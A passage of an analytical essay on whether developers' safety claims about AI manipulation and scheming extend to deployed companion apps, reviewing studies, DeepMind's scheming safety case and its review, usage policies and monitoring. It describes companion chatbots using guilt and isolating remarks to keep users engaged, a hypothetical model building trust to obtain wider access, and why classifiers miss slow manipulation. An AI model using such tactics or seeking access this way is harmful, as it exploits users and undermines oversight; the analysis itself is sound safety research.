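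Longer contact can also do some good. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes a six-week study in which students with a wellness companion reported better wellbeing than students without one. But the longest study, *Living with AI Companions* (2026), found that sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing and less contact with people. It surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart. It was not an experiment, and only 439 of the original 1,182 users answered the second survey.

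### How companion apps keep people talking

Participants in these trials talked to research chatbots on a schedule, whereas commercial companion apps have a financial interest in longer conversations, and some try to prolong a chat when the user says goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on popular apps, including Replika, Chai and Character.AI. A language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a character and then said goodbye. In 37% of cases, the character replied with one of six manipulative tactics, such as guilt ("You're leaving already?") or a hint that it had something more to reveal.

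These characters had chatted with the "user" for only a few minutes, so the tactics don't require a long relationship. The app can use them only if the user says they are leaving. In logs from three chatbots, 12% to 23% of conversations contained a farewell, and the share was higher in longer ones. The people most absorbed in a conversation are therefore the most likely to give the app that chance.

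In experiments with 3,300 American adults, manipulative farewells increased people's activity after saying goodbye by up to 14 times, though from a low baseline, because people normally do very little at that point. De Freitas and colleagues traced the effect to curiosity and anger at being held back, not to enjoyment. The same tactics made people more inclined to leave the app for good, especially when the message was needy or coercive. A tactic that prolongs one session could therefore lose the customer later, and a single-session experiment can't show which effect is larger.

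Friendlier messages may keep people coming back with less resentment. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) collected users' own accounts of their AI companions. As one user left for school, his companion asked him to come back that night because "I want to hear how it all went." Mia's message about the interview is much the same. It may be kind, and it also gives the user a reason to return.

The clearest evidence that a deployer can increase continued use comes from an older experiment on Chai. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) took GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters that was small even then, and fine-tuned it on novels. They then added an engagement scorer, which in the first tests chose among four candidate replies. Some versions of the scorer learned from whether users answered, and others from star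 ratings or from how often users asked for a different reply.

Chai compared this system with the same chatbot without a scorer, using randomly chosen groups of real users. Conversations became up to 70% longer, and the share of new users active on the thirtieth day rose by more than 30%, for example from 10 in every 100 users to about 13. Training the scorer on a longer log also improved it, and a version trained on 24 million examples lengthened conversations by about 50%. The app gained this advantage from data on its users' behaviour, which the developer of the underlying model would not have had.

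Irvine and colleagues treated longer conversations as a sign that people were enjoying themselves. The farewell experiments give a reason to doubt this, because people in them stayed longer without enjoying it more. The Chai results cover only app use, so they don't establish whether users became happier, more dependent or easier to persuade.

### Which effects have grown with time

Attachment, time spent, belief change and harmful action are different outcomes, and one doesn't guarantee the next. For example, someone can miss a character badly and still ignore its opinion on pensions. The table separates outcomes that have been shown to grow with repeated contact from those measured only once or not at all.

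| Outcome | Has it grown with repeated contact? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attachment | Yes, by modest amounts | Closeness rose over five days (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues). Sadness at parting rose over four weeks, mostly in the last one (Kirk and colleagues). |
| Time spent | No | Daily use stayed at about five minutes for four weeks, close to the required minimum (Fang and colleagues). Chai's gains came from selecting replies. |
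| Belief change | Unknown | One conversation can have effects that last for months, but no published result compares a late attempt at persuasion with an early one. |
| Willingness to act on advice | Mixed | It rose slightly over five days (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues) but not over three weeks (Ibrahim and colleagues). |
| Harmful action | Unknown | Families have made such claims in lawsuits, but no trial here tested it. |

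The row on belief change matters most for a developer's claim that its model can't manipulate people dangerously, and some of the missing data already exist. Every week, Kirk and colleagues had their chatbots discuss moral dilemmas with participants and talk to them about giving part of a £5 bonus to charity, but they left those results for a separate paper. Since they also randomised memory, the results could show whether a chatbot becomes more persuasive over a month and whether its notes contribute.

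### A trial that could isolate memory and outreach

Two randomised tests have examined memory, but there appear to be none of outreach, where the character messages the user first. The researchers set the schedule in the trials described here, and Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues also sent up to three reminders to people who hadn't yet finished a day's session. These trials therefore can't be used to measure the effect of outreach.

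Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) came nearest to a field test of outreach in *Where the Evidence Lives*. They built Lita, a companion on the workplace chat service Slack that could start conversations, and deployed it for a month with nine colleagues at a Japanese company. Users answered 22.4% of Lita's unprompted messages and 72.6% of its replies to their own messages. The study had no version of Lita without outreach, so the effect of outreach on the relationship is unknown.

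Lita also shows why researchers should check the software used in a trial. Two of its three memory layers never combined new observations with old ones, because the code looked for spaces between words and the Japanese notes had none. Users still rated Lita's recall of earlier conversations above the midpoint of the scale. If researchers had relied on those ratings, they might have credited a memory system that was mostly broken.

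A better trial could give everyone the same companion for twelve weeks and randomise three things separately:

1. Whether the companion has memory of earlier conversations.
2. Whether the character can write first. Everyone else would get a plain notification from the app at similar times, so that the comparison isolates the character's message from the effect of a reminder.
3. Whether the attempt at persuasion comes in week 1, week 6 or week 12. It should concern something harmless but real, such as how to divide a bonus between two charities.

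In week 12, half of the participants assigned to be persuaded would hear the argument from the character they know, and the other half would hear it from an unfamiliar character on the same model. If the familiar character were more persuasive, the relationship would probably be the reason, since both groups would have spent twelve weeks with a chatbot. The researchers would need to follow up with people who quit, because those who stay are probably the ones who like the character. They would also need to measure opinions again some months later.

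Such a trial would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two equal groups, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 15.7 × s² ÷ d²

people, where s is the standard deviation of the outcome. If opinions vary by 20 points and the effect of memory is 2 points, that means about 1,570 people with memory and 1,570 without. The same 3,140 people could also test outreach, because the two assignments are independent. Finding out whether memory makes outreach more effective would take about four times as many people if that extra effect were also 2 points. Comparing the familiar and unfamiliar characters would need another 1,570 in each of those groups.

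A university would struggle to pay for that, but a companion company might not. Chai's 2023 retention tests had at least 10,000 new users in each group. A company that already sends unprompted messages could withhold them from a random group of users, though it would still have to measure something other than whether users came back.

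## Can a claim about the model hold for a system that someone else builds from it?

Nobody has run a trial like that yet, so a developer that wants its inability claim to cover products like Mia has to extend the results of short tests by argument. Step by step, the argument is:

1. The model stayed below the threshold in the configurations the developer tested.
2. The deployed system is no more capable of manipulation than those configurations.
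3. Therefore the deployed system is below the threshold too.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Most of the work developers have published addresses the first premise. Google, for example, recruited 610 people to test Gemini 3 Pro. The second premise concerns software that may not have existed when the tests took place.

Memory, a persona and outreach can affect the second premise but not the first, because nothing a deployer adds later changes what happened in the developer's test. Memory gives the system information about the user that the tested model lacked. A persona may make the user care what the character thinks, and outreach lets the system choose when and how often to try to influence the user. Each addition might make little difference, but a test that leaves it out can't show that.

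*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) makes the stronger claim that nobody can assess a model's safety apart from the system around it. That seems too strong for some dangers. If a model lacks the knowledge needed to make a nerve agent, a persona card won't supply it. Manipulation is harder for the developer to assess from the model alone, because its success depends so much on who the user is and how they feel about the character.

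A developer wouldn't need the second premise if it claimed only that the model was below the threshold as tested. The evidence for that claim might be good, but Mia's users would learn very little from it. So it matters which of the two claims a developer is making, and published safety documents can leave this unclear.

### What DeepMind claimed about Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025, Google DeepMind published an inability safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer didn't intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of a highly skilled person and a basic awareness of its own situation, and that Gemini did not have both. Scheming is a different risk from the manipulation of app users, but the argument has the same structure.

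*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes a review that took about four person-months. The reviewers praised DeepMind for setting out its reasoning unusually clearly and for releasing its tests, but they couldn't tell which system the claim covered. "AI model" could have meant the parameters alone; the parameters plus agent software, memory and tools; or the whole arrangement, including the staff who supervise it.

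The reviewers drew up their own description of a realistic system with eleven components, including the software that assembles the model's input, a memory store, a gateway to tools, and the people who approve the work. DeepMind's tests covered one of the eleven, the language model.

This matters even for abilities that seem to belong to the model. Barrett and colleagues point out that a model may acquire some of its situational awareness in training and some during use, from its instructions, retrieved text, memory and repeated interactions. A test of the model alone could therefore detect little situational awareness even if the model will have plenty in use. Similarly, a model has no information about a particular user's weak spots at release, but Mia's database would supply it.

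The scope of the claim also varied within the document. A diagram of the argument stated that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", while the text mostly discussed harm through scheming, and the abstract called the model "almost certainly incapable" of it. The safety case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. The safety case didn't define severe harm, so the reviewers defined it as a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

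The reviewers also judged that the test results gave moderate support to the narrow claim that Gemini did not reliably show top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed. They found only weak support for the broad claim that it lacked the stealth that would matter in deployment. Their ratings for situational awareness followed the same pattern. A developer needs the second premise to get from the narrow claim to the broad one.

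This review was deliberately hostile. The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. They had little contact with DeepMind, and they applied the standards for a release decision to a document that may have been only research. But the uncertainty about what "AI model" included would be a problem whether the document was meant to support a release decision or only to report research.

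### From one conversation to ninety days

Even if the deployed system were identical to the one tested, people would use it far more. To be 99% confident that a model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time, which is the example standard that Dassanayake and colleagues give, testers need about 4,600 conversations without a single success. Suppose a developer managed that, and a user then talked to Mia five times a day for 90 days, which makes 450 conversations. If each had a 0.1% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success would be

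1 − 0.999⁴⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

or about 36%. In an app with 10,000 such users, that would be about 3,600 people.

This is roughly the worst case that the test fails to rule out, not a forecast. Testers would also expect 4,600 straight failures from a model that succeeds once in a million conversations, and for that model the 90-day figure would be only 0.045%.

The calculation does show that a limit per conversation means little without an estimate of the number of conversations. Dassanayake and colleagues also give an example of a limit for a whole deployment, a one-in-a-million chance per year that the model copies its own parameters to an outside server. To connect the two kinds of limit, a developer has to estimate the number of attempts, which it can do for its own staff but hardly for an app it doesn't know about.

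To keep the 90-day risk below 0.1%, the rate per conversation would have to be below about 1 in 450,000. Testers would need around 2.1 million separate conversations without a success to establish that with 99% confidence. They could instead ask 4,600 people to use a companion with memory for 90 days each. This would involve the same number of conversations, but it would include the effects of memory and wouldn't require testers to assume that one person's conversations are independent.

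Independence means that knowing the result of one conversation doesn't help you predict the next. That is unlikely when the same two parties talk every day, partly because some people are more susceptible than others. If one person in 1,000 gives in every time and nobody else ever does, the average rate is still 0.1% per conversation, but after 90 days the model has succeeded with only 0.1% of people, because every success involves the same people. A test that uses each volunteer once can't distinguish this population from one in which everybody is slightly susceptible.

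Memory could raise or lower the figure. Mia's notes might record which arguments failed, so that the next attempt is better. If the success rate started at 0.1% and doubled each month, the chance of at least one success in 90 days would be about 65%. But the user also remembers, and someone who saw through a message that used guilt in April may be harder to persuade with another in May. If the rate halved each month instead, the chance would be about 23%. The published trials don't show which is closer to the truth.

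Some manipulation also takes more than one conversation. Dassanayake and colleagues describe a model that builds credibility by helping safety researchers, then asks them for wider access so that it can help more. When they hesitate, it points to its record. Testers who ran only separate, single conversations would never see this approach succeed, however many they ran.

### Whether the model's own limits cap the system

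A developer might reply that a database and a timer aren't persuasive. The model writes every sentence Mia sends, while the database only holds what the user told her and the timer only sets when she writes. If the model can't work out what would persuade a person, more stored text won't help. On this view, a thorough test of the model at its best would also set an upper limit on how persuasive anything built on it could be.

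This argument has some merit, because an engagement scorer can only choose among drafts the model has written. If none of them would work, choosing the best one achieves nothing. The experiments on people also give the developer some support. Information about the user added less than a point to persuasion in Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations, and memory made little difference to attachment in Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial.

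A test of single conversations shows only what the model can do in one conversation, and a deployed system can have hundreds with each user. A con artist who forgot everything overnight could charm someone for an afternoon but couldn't carry out a month-long fraud, though they might manage it with a diary and an alarm clock.

Dassanayake and colleagues consider three abilities necessary for manipulation, and ordinary software can partly replace two of them. A deployer can write a long-term plan into a schedule, with questions about the user's family in week one and a pitch for the yearly subscription in week six. The deployer can also use the persona text to tell the model where it is running and whom it is talking to, which covers much of the situational awareness it needs. The third ability, understanding what other people think and feel, is harder to supply, but a deployer could have a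 stronger model from another company read the conversations and write the notes. The limit on manipulation would then depend on the best model in the system, which may not be the one whose developer made the claim.

A system can also outperform its model. Hackenburg and colleagues' scorer made the smaller Llama model about one and a half times as persuasive, so a developer that had tested only the model would have missed about a third of the system's effect. Closed models from large developers gained much less, so the cap on such gains may be lower for models that are already good.

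Parts that are harmless separately can also cause harm together. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a chatbot that a company provides for its employees' mental health. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights, another firm's software classifies the result as a crisis, and a language model writes a response suited to a crisis. The employee's moment of stress ends in a formal report. Testing the language model alone would reveal no fault. Neumann and Singh have no data on how often this happens, but companies already sell all the components in the example.

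The developer's objection is therefore reasonable for short interactions, where the quality of each message matters most. It is much weaker for a companion app, where the deployer also controls how many attempts the model makes, when it makes them and what information it has about the user.

### Testing the strongest system anyone is likely to build

The most direct way to support the second premise is to build and test the strongest system a deployer is likely to make. If that system stays below the threshold, weaker ones should too.

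This is feasible for a model behind an API. The software for adding a persona, memory and outreach can be free, and the developer can get some idea of what its customers build from the API calls they send. The main expense is recruiting people to use the resulting system for months.

Google has committed to try to assess the systems that others will probably build with its model. In a note on the risk that AI speeds up AI research, Google DeepMind warns that outsiders may work much harder to bring out a model's abilities than Google works to assess the danger, so tests should be conservative. Google DeepMind considers this less of a problem for that particular risk because Google, as an AI company, doesn't expect anyone else to work much harder on AI research than it does, which makes its own progress a useful guide.

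That reassurance doesn't carry over to companion apps, because their makers' whole business is keeping users attached, and they can learn from those users every day. Chai trained one of its scorers on 24 million examples, while 421 people talked to the chatbot in Google's test of Gemini 3 Pro. So Google's warning probably applies more to manipulation than to the risk it was written about.

If the model has open weights, the strongest system anyone is likely to build from it will use a version retrained to remove its refusals or make it more persuasive. The developer can retrain the model this way itself before release, and should, since thousands of such altered models are already in circulation. But it would also have to anticipate every method people invent for as long as anyone keeps a copy. In 2028, a hobbyist could combine a model from 2026 with a much better memory system and scorer.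 By then, though, people who want to manipulate others will probably have stronger open models to choose from, so the old one would add little to the danger.

### Leaving a margin

A developer that can't test the strongest system can require the tested model to stay well below the threshold. Dassanayake and colleagues recommend this buffer for indirect arguments, but it is hard to decide how large it should be.

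Suppose a developer considers a system dangerous if one conversation shifts opinions by 12 points out of 100, a threshold invented for this example. If a deployer's additions could make a model 1.5 times as persuasive, as the scorer did with the smaller Llama, the tested model would have to stay below 8 points. If a deployer combined three additions that each had that effect, and the effects multiplied, the model would become about 3.4 times as persuasive and the limit would fall to roughly 3.6 points. Nobody has measured whether such effects multiply. But the models in Hackenburg and colleagues' study averaged 8.3 points, so a margin wide enough to be safe could easily rule out the inability claim for models already on sale.

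Developers haven't published much about how they choose their margins. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave only 25% on this point to a framework whose quoted wording matches Google's. The evaluators had to infer that its "safety buffer" was probably meant to cover improvements made after training, and they asked for the forecasts behind it. They also noted that such improvements go further with reasoning models, because a user can often get more ability by paying for more computation.

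A margin also works only if the additions have moderate effects. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, a note from a harmless chore made Sonnet 4.6 about 200 times as likely to go ahead with a high-stakes task without asking. Few developers would have allowed for an increase that large. This was a loss of caution, though, and an ability to manipulate may not increase in the same way.

The same model needs a wider margin if its weights are open. If the model is available only through an API, the margin has to last only until the developer notices a problem and restricts or withdraws the model. A downloaded copy can stay in use indefinitely, while methods for getting more out of it improve.

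### Stating assumptions of use

A developer can also narrow the claim to say only that the model is below the threshold under certain conditions. The car industry has long experience with such claims. ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, uses the term "safety element out of context" for a product, such as a microcontroller or a piece of general-purpose software, whose maker may not know which car it will go into. The part of the standard that explains the idea, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, is guidance and sets no requirements of its own.

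ZVEI's *Best Practice Guideline*, from a German electrical industry association, describes how this works for software:

1. The supplier assumes which safety requirements the component will have to meet and what surroundings it will work in.
2. It develops the component on that basis and writes a safety case for the component alone.
3. It lists its assumptions of use in a safety manual for the buyer.
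4. The buyer who builds the component into a larger system, called the integrator, checks that the assumed requirements match the real ones and that the system meets every assumption.
5. If they don't match, the integrator adds safety measures or finds another component.

The chipmaker Microchip likewise tells integrators in a safety manual that they must verify and fulfil all of its assumptions.

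One of ZVEI's examples is a steering lock that must engage only when the car is stopped. If the software wrongly reads the speed as zero, it could lock the steering of a moving car. A supplier that sold the locking software separately would have to state that it assumes the speed signal is reliable, and the carmaker would have to make sure it is.

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) likens this procedure to the tests that AI developers run before release. A safety manual for Gemini 3 Pro could take its assumptions from the manipulation test that Google described. The following list is hypothetical.

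| Feature of the test | Assumption of use | Does Mia meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| No memory of the participant mentioned | The system has no notes from earlier conversations | No, she has months of notes |
| No way for the model to start a conversation mentioned | The system writes only in reply | No, she writes at nine in the evening |
| Volunteers who had just met the chatbot | Users have no attachment to the character | No, at least for some users |
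| No choice among several drafts mentioned | Users receive the model's first reply | Not if the app has an engagement scorer |
| The model as Google trained it | No further fine-tuning | Yes, until the deployer trains it on winning replies |

Under the car industry's procedure, Mia's maker couldn't rely on Google's result and would have to run its own tests, add safeguards or change the product. That seems sensible, because only the deployer knows what the product does. A manual could also help by giving figures for common configurations. Gringras proposes that developers publish safety scores with the "number needed to harm" in the expected deployment, a measure borrowed from medicine. For the map-reduce software in that study, the number was 14, or one additional unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

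The comparison with car parts fails in several ways, however. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning parts, but not how well a system performs when it works as intended. A companion app that keeps a lonely user talking until two in the morning may be working as its maker intended. Companion apps fit better under safety of the intended function, which McDermid and colleagues describe as a separate branch of safety engineering for products that are dangerous even when nothing has failed.

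The method is hard to apply even to a car part when the part has many possible uses. One of the three authors advised on a flat electric motor that a carmaker might fit to every wheel, to the rear wheels only, or to the rear axle and each front wheel. Analysing every possible layout was more complex than analysing a single actual design. The possible personas for a language model far outnumber the motor's few layouts, because anyone can write a new persona in a minute.

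Unneeded functions are a problem too. According to ZVEI, the standard allows a component to contain functions that the car doesn't need, provided the integrator can make sure they stay off. A companion app doesn't need guilt-tripping messages, but nobody can reliably switch off a language model's ability to write them. In Yue and colleagues' simulations, instructions to respect the user's autonomy reduced emotional blackmail but didn't guarantee that it would stop.

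The integrators also differ in their ability to test what they build. A carmaker employs safety engineers and can measure whether a speed signal is reliable. The deployer of an AI character may be one person, like the anonymous operator of MJ Rathbun, and has no comparable way to measure how attached a user has become.

With an API, the developer can make its assumptions part of the terms of access and check some of them in the text that passes through its servers. With open weights, deployers can run the model without reading those assumptions. A conditional claim also lacks the main advantage of an inability claim, which is that an inability claim holds without anyone's cooperation. An open-weight developer that states its assumptions at least makes the limits of its evidence clear, but this doesn't help users whose deployer ignores them.

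### Testing again when the configuration changes

Even a well-supported claim goes out of date. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises AI safety cases for concentrating on the moment of release. In established safety engineering, engineers start a safety case when they begin to design a system and update it until the system is retired. Much of their confidence in an aircraft engine, for example, comes from decisions they made while designing it, so they don't consider it safe merely because it passed its final tests.

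Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers state in advance what would trigger a reassessment, such as a new version of the model, a jump in ability or a change in how people use it. DeepMind's safety case covered "immediate successors" of the model for four months and included no measurable condition that would end its validity sooner. The triggers in Google's current framework don't include changes that customers make.

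Some of a deployer's changes would make clear triggers because they happen on a known date, such as the day Mia's maker switches on outreach or starts to fine-tune the model. But memory grows with every conversation, and an OpenClaw agent can rewrite its own persona overnight. For changes like these, the trigger would have to be an amount. For example, a developer might claim that its result holds for up to 30 days of stored conversations, if it had tested the model with that much. To find the right limit, the developer could adapt Al-Tawaha and colleagues' method, which involves asking a model the same questions repeatedly as its memory grows.

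Changes by the developer can invalidate a deployer's tests as well. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* lists model updates among the things an AI system's owner doesn't control. If OpenAI updated the model behind Tolan, Portola's earlier tests might no longer apply, even though Portola had changed nothing.

The developer of a popular API model can't repeat a study of 610 people whenever a customer edits a persona. It could run an automated check after small changes and save human trials for large ones. Google DeepMind may already use lighter versions of its tests, including automated benchmarks, to confirm that new versions of its own models remain below the critical levels. But an automated check for manipulation would mostly count suspicious phrases or score simulated conversations, and Akbulut and colleagues found that the amount of manipulative language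 poorly predicts its effect on people.

The developer of an open-weight model can retest it at any time, with whatever memory systems and scorers have appeared since release. If the model then crosses the threshold, the developer can publish a warning and hold back the next version, but it can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded, and it may not know who has them.

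## Can a developer keep deployers within the conditions it tested?

A developer that tested its model without memory, outreach or a long relationship could require those conditions in its terms, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't. They forbid certain harms and leave the configuration to the deployer, so Mia's maker could follow every rule and still run a system unlike anything the developer tested. All three companies can at least monitor calls to their models and close a deployer's account. A developer that releases open weights can rely only on its licence and whatever behaviour it trained into the model.

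### What the usage policies forbid

OpenAI has the broadest rule on manipulation. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, bar customers from using its services "to manipulate or deceive people" or to exploit their vulnerabilities. A guilt-inducing message about empty evenings would probably break that rule.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which the policy tracker ConductAtlas dates to 12 November 2026, is worded more narrowly. It rules out products that use "subliminal, manipulative, or deceptive techniques to distort behavior by impairing decision-making". To apply it to Mia, somebody would have to argue that her message impaired the user's decision-making, which is hard to do for a single text.

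Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) prohibits fraud, impersonation and other kinds of deception, but Google has no rule against manipulation itself. A message can manipulate people by making them feel guilty without containing anything false.

None of the three policies mentions companion apps. OpenAI recently revised its policy, but the changes concerned minors, high-stakes decisions, national security, resellers and the training of rival models, according to its *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026). The rules that affect companion apps most directly are about sex. Anthropic forbids erotic chats and Google forbids content made for sexual gratification, while OpenAI's policy has no general ban on erotic chat with adults.

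| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | General ban | Ban on techniques that distort behaviour by impairing decisions | No general rule, but a ban on fraud and deception |
| Users under 18 | Deployers may serve them, with limits on content | Deployers may serve them, under extra guidelines | No apps aimed at minors or likely to attract them |
| Telling users that they are talking to an AI | No general duty | A duty, at the start of each session or in the app's interface | No general duty |
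| Memory | No time limit, but a ban on some profiling | No time limit, but restrictions on some profiling | Time limits only for results from Search and Maps |
| Outreach | Ban on spam | Ban on spam | Ban on spam |

Google's time limits on memory protect Google's own data. If Mia recommended a restaurant from Google Maps, her maker could keep that result in the chat history for at most six months under Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026). Those terms set no limit on how long it could keep the note about the breakup. Google also lets deployers show Maps results only to the user who prompted them, so Mia probably couldn't include a restaurant tip in her message at nine, though she could mention the breakup.

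OpenAI's ban on profiling might go further. It bars customers from using its models to classify people by their social behaviour or personal traits, or to infer sensitive attributes. Read literally, the ban covers a stored note about a user such as "has trusted her own judgement less since the breakup". But OpenAI presumably reads it more narrowly, because it has promoted Tolan, an app that keeps notes on the mood of past conversations. Anthropic restricts systems that infer people's emotions, but exempts consumer apps whose users have opted in.

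The closest any of these policies comes to regulating outreach is banning spam, but a nightly message to someone who installed the app for companionship isn't spam in the ordinary sense.

Developers could easily write stricter terms. OpenAI already requires its approval before a customer uses its models for national security work, and Google reserves the right to review apps with looser safety settings. Either company could similarly require approval for unprompted messages or for memory that goes back more than 30 days. The developer's assumptions about how customers use its model would then become contractual duties for those customers, but the developer would have to find out which of them had such features.

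### What developers know about their customers

Until October 2022, customers had to get OpenAI's approval before launching an application, and until that November they had to register it. OpenAI then replaced registration with automated and manual checks for violations, according to the changelog on its policy page, so it no longer had a list of what people were building.

In March 2026, the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, reported on its attempts to sign up as a developer with AI companies. According to Landymore's *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked what the testers intended to build and whether it was for minors. PIRG then built a chatbot that imitated a talking teddy bear on three of the platforms, in under 15 minutes each.

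Anthropic's was one of the three, according to NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*, so the company's question didn't stop the group. NBC News also found that Anthropic's extra guidelines on minors never appeared to developers who signed up as individuals, so a hobbyist could build a children's character without learning that the guidelines existed.

A developer that doesn't catch a test chatbot might still catch a real toy once children start to use it, but PIRG's search of online shops suggests that this doesn't happen reliably. PIRG found five toys whose makers claimed to use Gemini, which Google forbids in products for children, and more than 20 whose makers claimed to use OpenAI's models. Some of the listings misspelled the names of OpenAI's products, so some of the claims may be false.

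A developer may not be able to tell whether a product uses its models. Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reports that when PIRG criticised a toy from Alilo in December 2025, OpenAI said it had no direct relationship with Alilo, had seen no activity from its domain and was looking into it. The toy could have reached OpenAI's models through another company's account, or it could have used a different developer's models.

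OpenAI's November 2026 policy addresses part of this problem by requiring companies to get prior approval before giving third parties direct access to its models. Apps that only use a model for their own features don't need approval, so the requirement leaves out most companion apps. That same month, PIRG published tests of seven AI toys. Two of them, including Alilo's bunny, gave sexually explicit answers, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026).

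### Why monitoring misses slow patterns

Developers look for violations mostly with classifiers, programs that label text as acceptable or not. A classifier that examines one call at a time works well when a single message is bad enough to stand out, such as one that tells a child how to light matches.

Manipulation by a companion could be much slower. Suppose the companion, Mia, remarks in March that a friend sounded a bit tired of the user, suggests in April that it might be nicer to stay in, and says in May that nobody else really listens. Each message is something a kind friend might say, but anyone who read all three together would worry.

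Making the classifier stricter doesn't help much, because of false alarms. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, and a user receives 450 messages over 90 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99⁴⁵⁰ ≈ 0.99

so a developer that investigated every flag would end up investigating nearly every user. It has to set the bar high enough to keep the number of flags manageable, and mild messages then pass.

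Counting across many messages is more promising. In the earlier example of an engagement scorer, guilt-laden messages made up 5% of the model's drafts but 34% of what users received. The developer can't see which draft the deployer sent, but the delivered message normally comes back in the next call as part of the conversation. With 100 delivered messages, the gap between the two rates would be wide enough to reveal both the scorer and its effect. This works only if the deployer sends the transcript word for word instead of a summary.

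To follow one user over time, the developer also has to know which calls belong to the same person. OpenAI and Anthropic let customers label calls with an anonymous code for each user, though a deployer that wants to hide a pattern could change the codes every week.

The logs may also be kept for only a limited time. Google stores prompts and replies from paying customers for a "limited period", solely to detect violations and meet legal duties. OpenAI has by default kept API logs for up to 30 days. If Mia makes one remark against the user's friends every two weeks, a 30-day log contains two or three of the 13 remarks the user receives in six months.

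Some customers have a zero data retention agreement, under which the developer doesn't keep the text of a call after answering it. A classifier can still check each call as it happens, but the developer can't go back to the text later to compare one month with another, investigate a complaint or run an improved classifier on old conversations. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want such an agreement, and so might the users of a companion app, who confide things they wouldn't want any company to store.

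A developer could reduce this conflict by storing scores instead of text. For each anonymous user code, it might keep a running count of messages that discouraged contact with other people, and call in a human reviewer only if the count rose. The count would contain nothing the user had said, but customers with zero data retention would probably still have to agree to it.

Developers could also limit memory through the memory features they host. If a deployer stores its notes on the developer's servers, the developer could scan all of them, delete old entries or refuse to supply notes older than those it tested with. This would enforce the limit without anyone having to detect a breach. But a deployer can keep a copy of the notes in its own database and paste them into the prompt as ordinary text, so the limit would work only on customers who had no reason to avoid it. To prevent this, the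 developer would have to make hosted memory compulsory for companion apps, which it would first have to identify.

### Two deployers that lost access

In the two best-known cases where OpenAI cut off a maker of AI characters, people outside OpenAI revealed the problem.

Project December was a website where people could write their own characters and talk to them. Jason Rohrer, an independent game designer, built it in 2020 and ran it partly on GPT-3, then OpenAI's strongest model. In July 2021, the San Francisco Chronicle told the story of a man who had used it to imitate his dead fiancée, and the site suddenly became popular. Rohrer told The Register that when he asked OpenAI for a higher usage limit, the company required him to filter the output, monitor conversations and stop letting users create their own characters. He refused, partly because he considered the conversations private,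 and OpenAI ended his access that September.

So a newspaper and the deployer himself had drawn OpenAI's attention to the site. OpenAI's conditions covered the configuration, including who could write a persona, and applied without proof that a character had hurt anybody. Its current usage policies contain no equivalent. Rohrer kept the site going on other models.

The second case began on 13 November 2025, when PIRG reported that Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy, had discussed sexual fetishes and explained where to find knives. Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities* notes that some of PIRG's conversations lasted up to an hour, and that safeguards can fail over that time. Daily Voice describes the same weakness in the toys PIRG tested a year later. A developer that tested only short exchanges could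 have missed this weakness.

OpenAI suspended FoloToy within days, and FoloToy pulled all its products from sale, according to Futurism. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the suspension to NPR (Michigan Public, 2025). About a week after withdrawing the toys, FoloToy announced that it had finished a safety review and was selling them again. AFP reported that Kumma was back on sale by 28 November (Malay Mail, 2025).

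It is unclear whether FoloToy regained access to OpenAI's models. In *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, Landymore found two versions of GPT-5.1 on the web page where Kumma's owners choose which model runs the toy. Despite the article's headline, neither company would confirm that OpenAI had lifted the suspension. In March 2026, FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1, but OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access remained revoked. FoloToy may have been advertising a model it didn't have, or it may have opened an account under another name. The second is quite plausible, given how easy PIRG found it to sign up.

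The suspension may still have done some good. Kumma behaved better when PIRG retested it in December, according to Ars Technica. But FoloToy was also facing worldwide news coverage just before Christmas, and that alone might have been enough to prompt the improvement. OpenAI also could not have fixed the toy by itself, because some of the advice about knives, pills and matches came from a model that was made by the French company Mistral and that owners could select from the same page.

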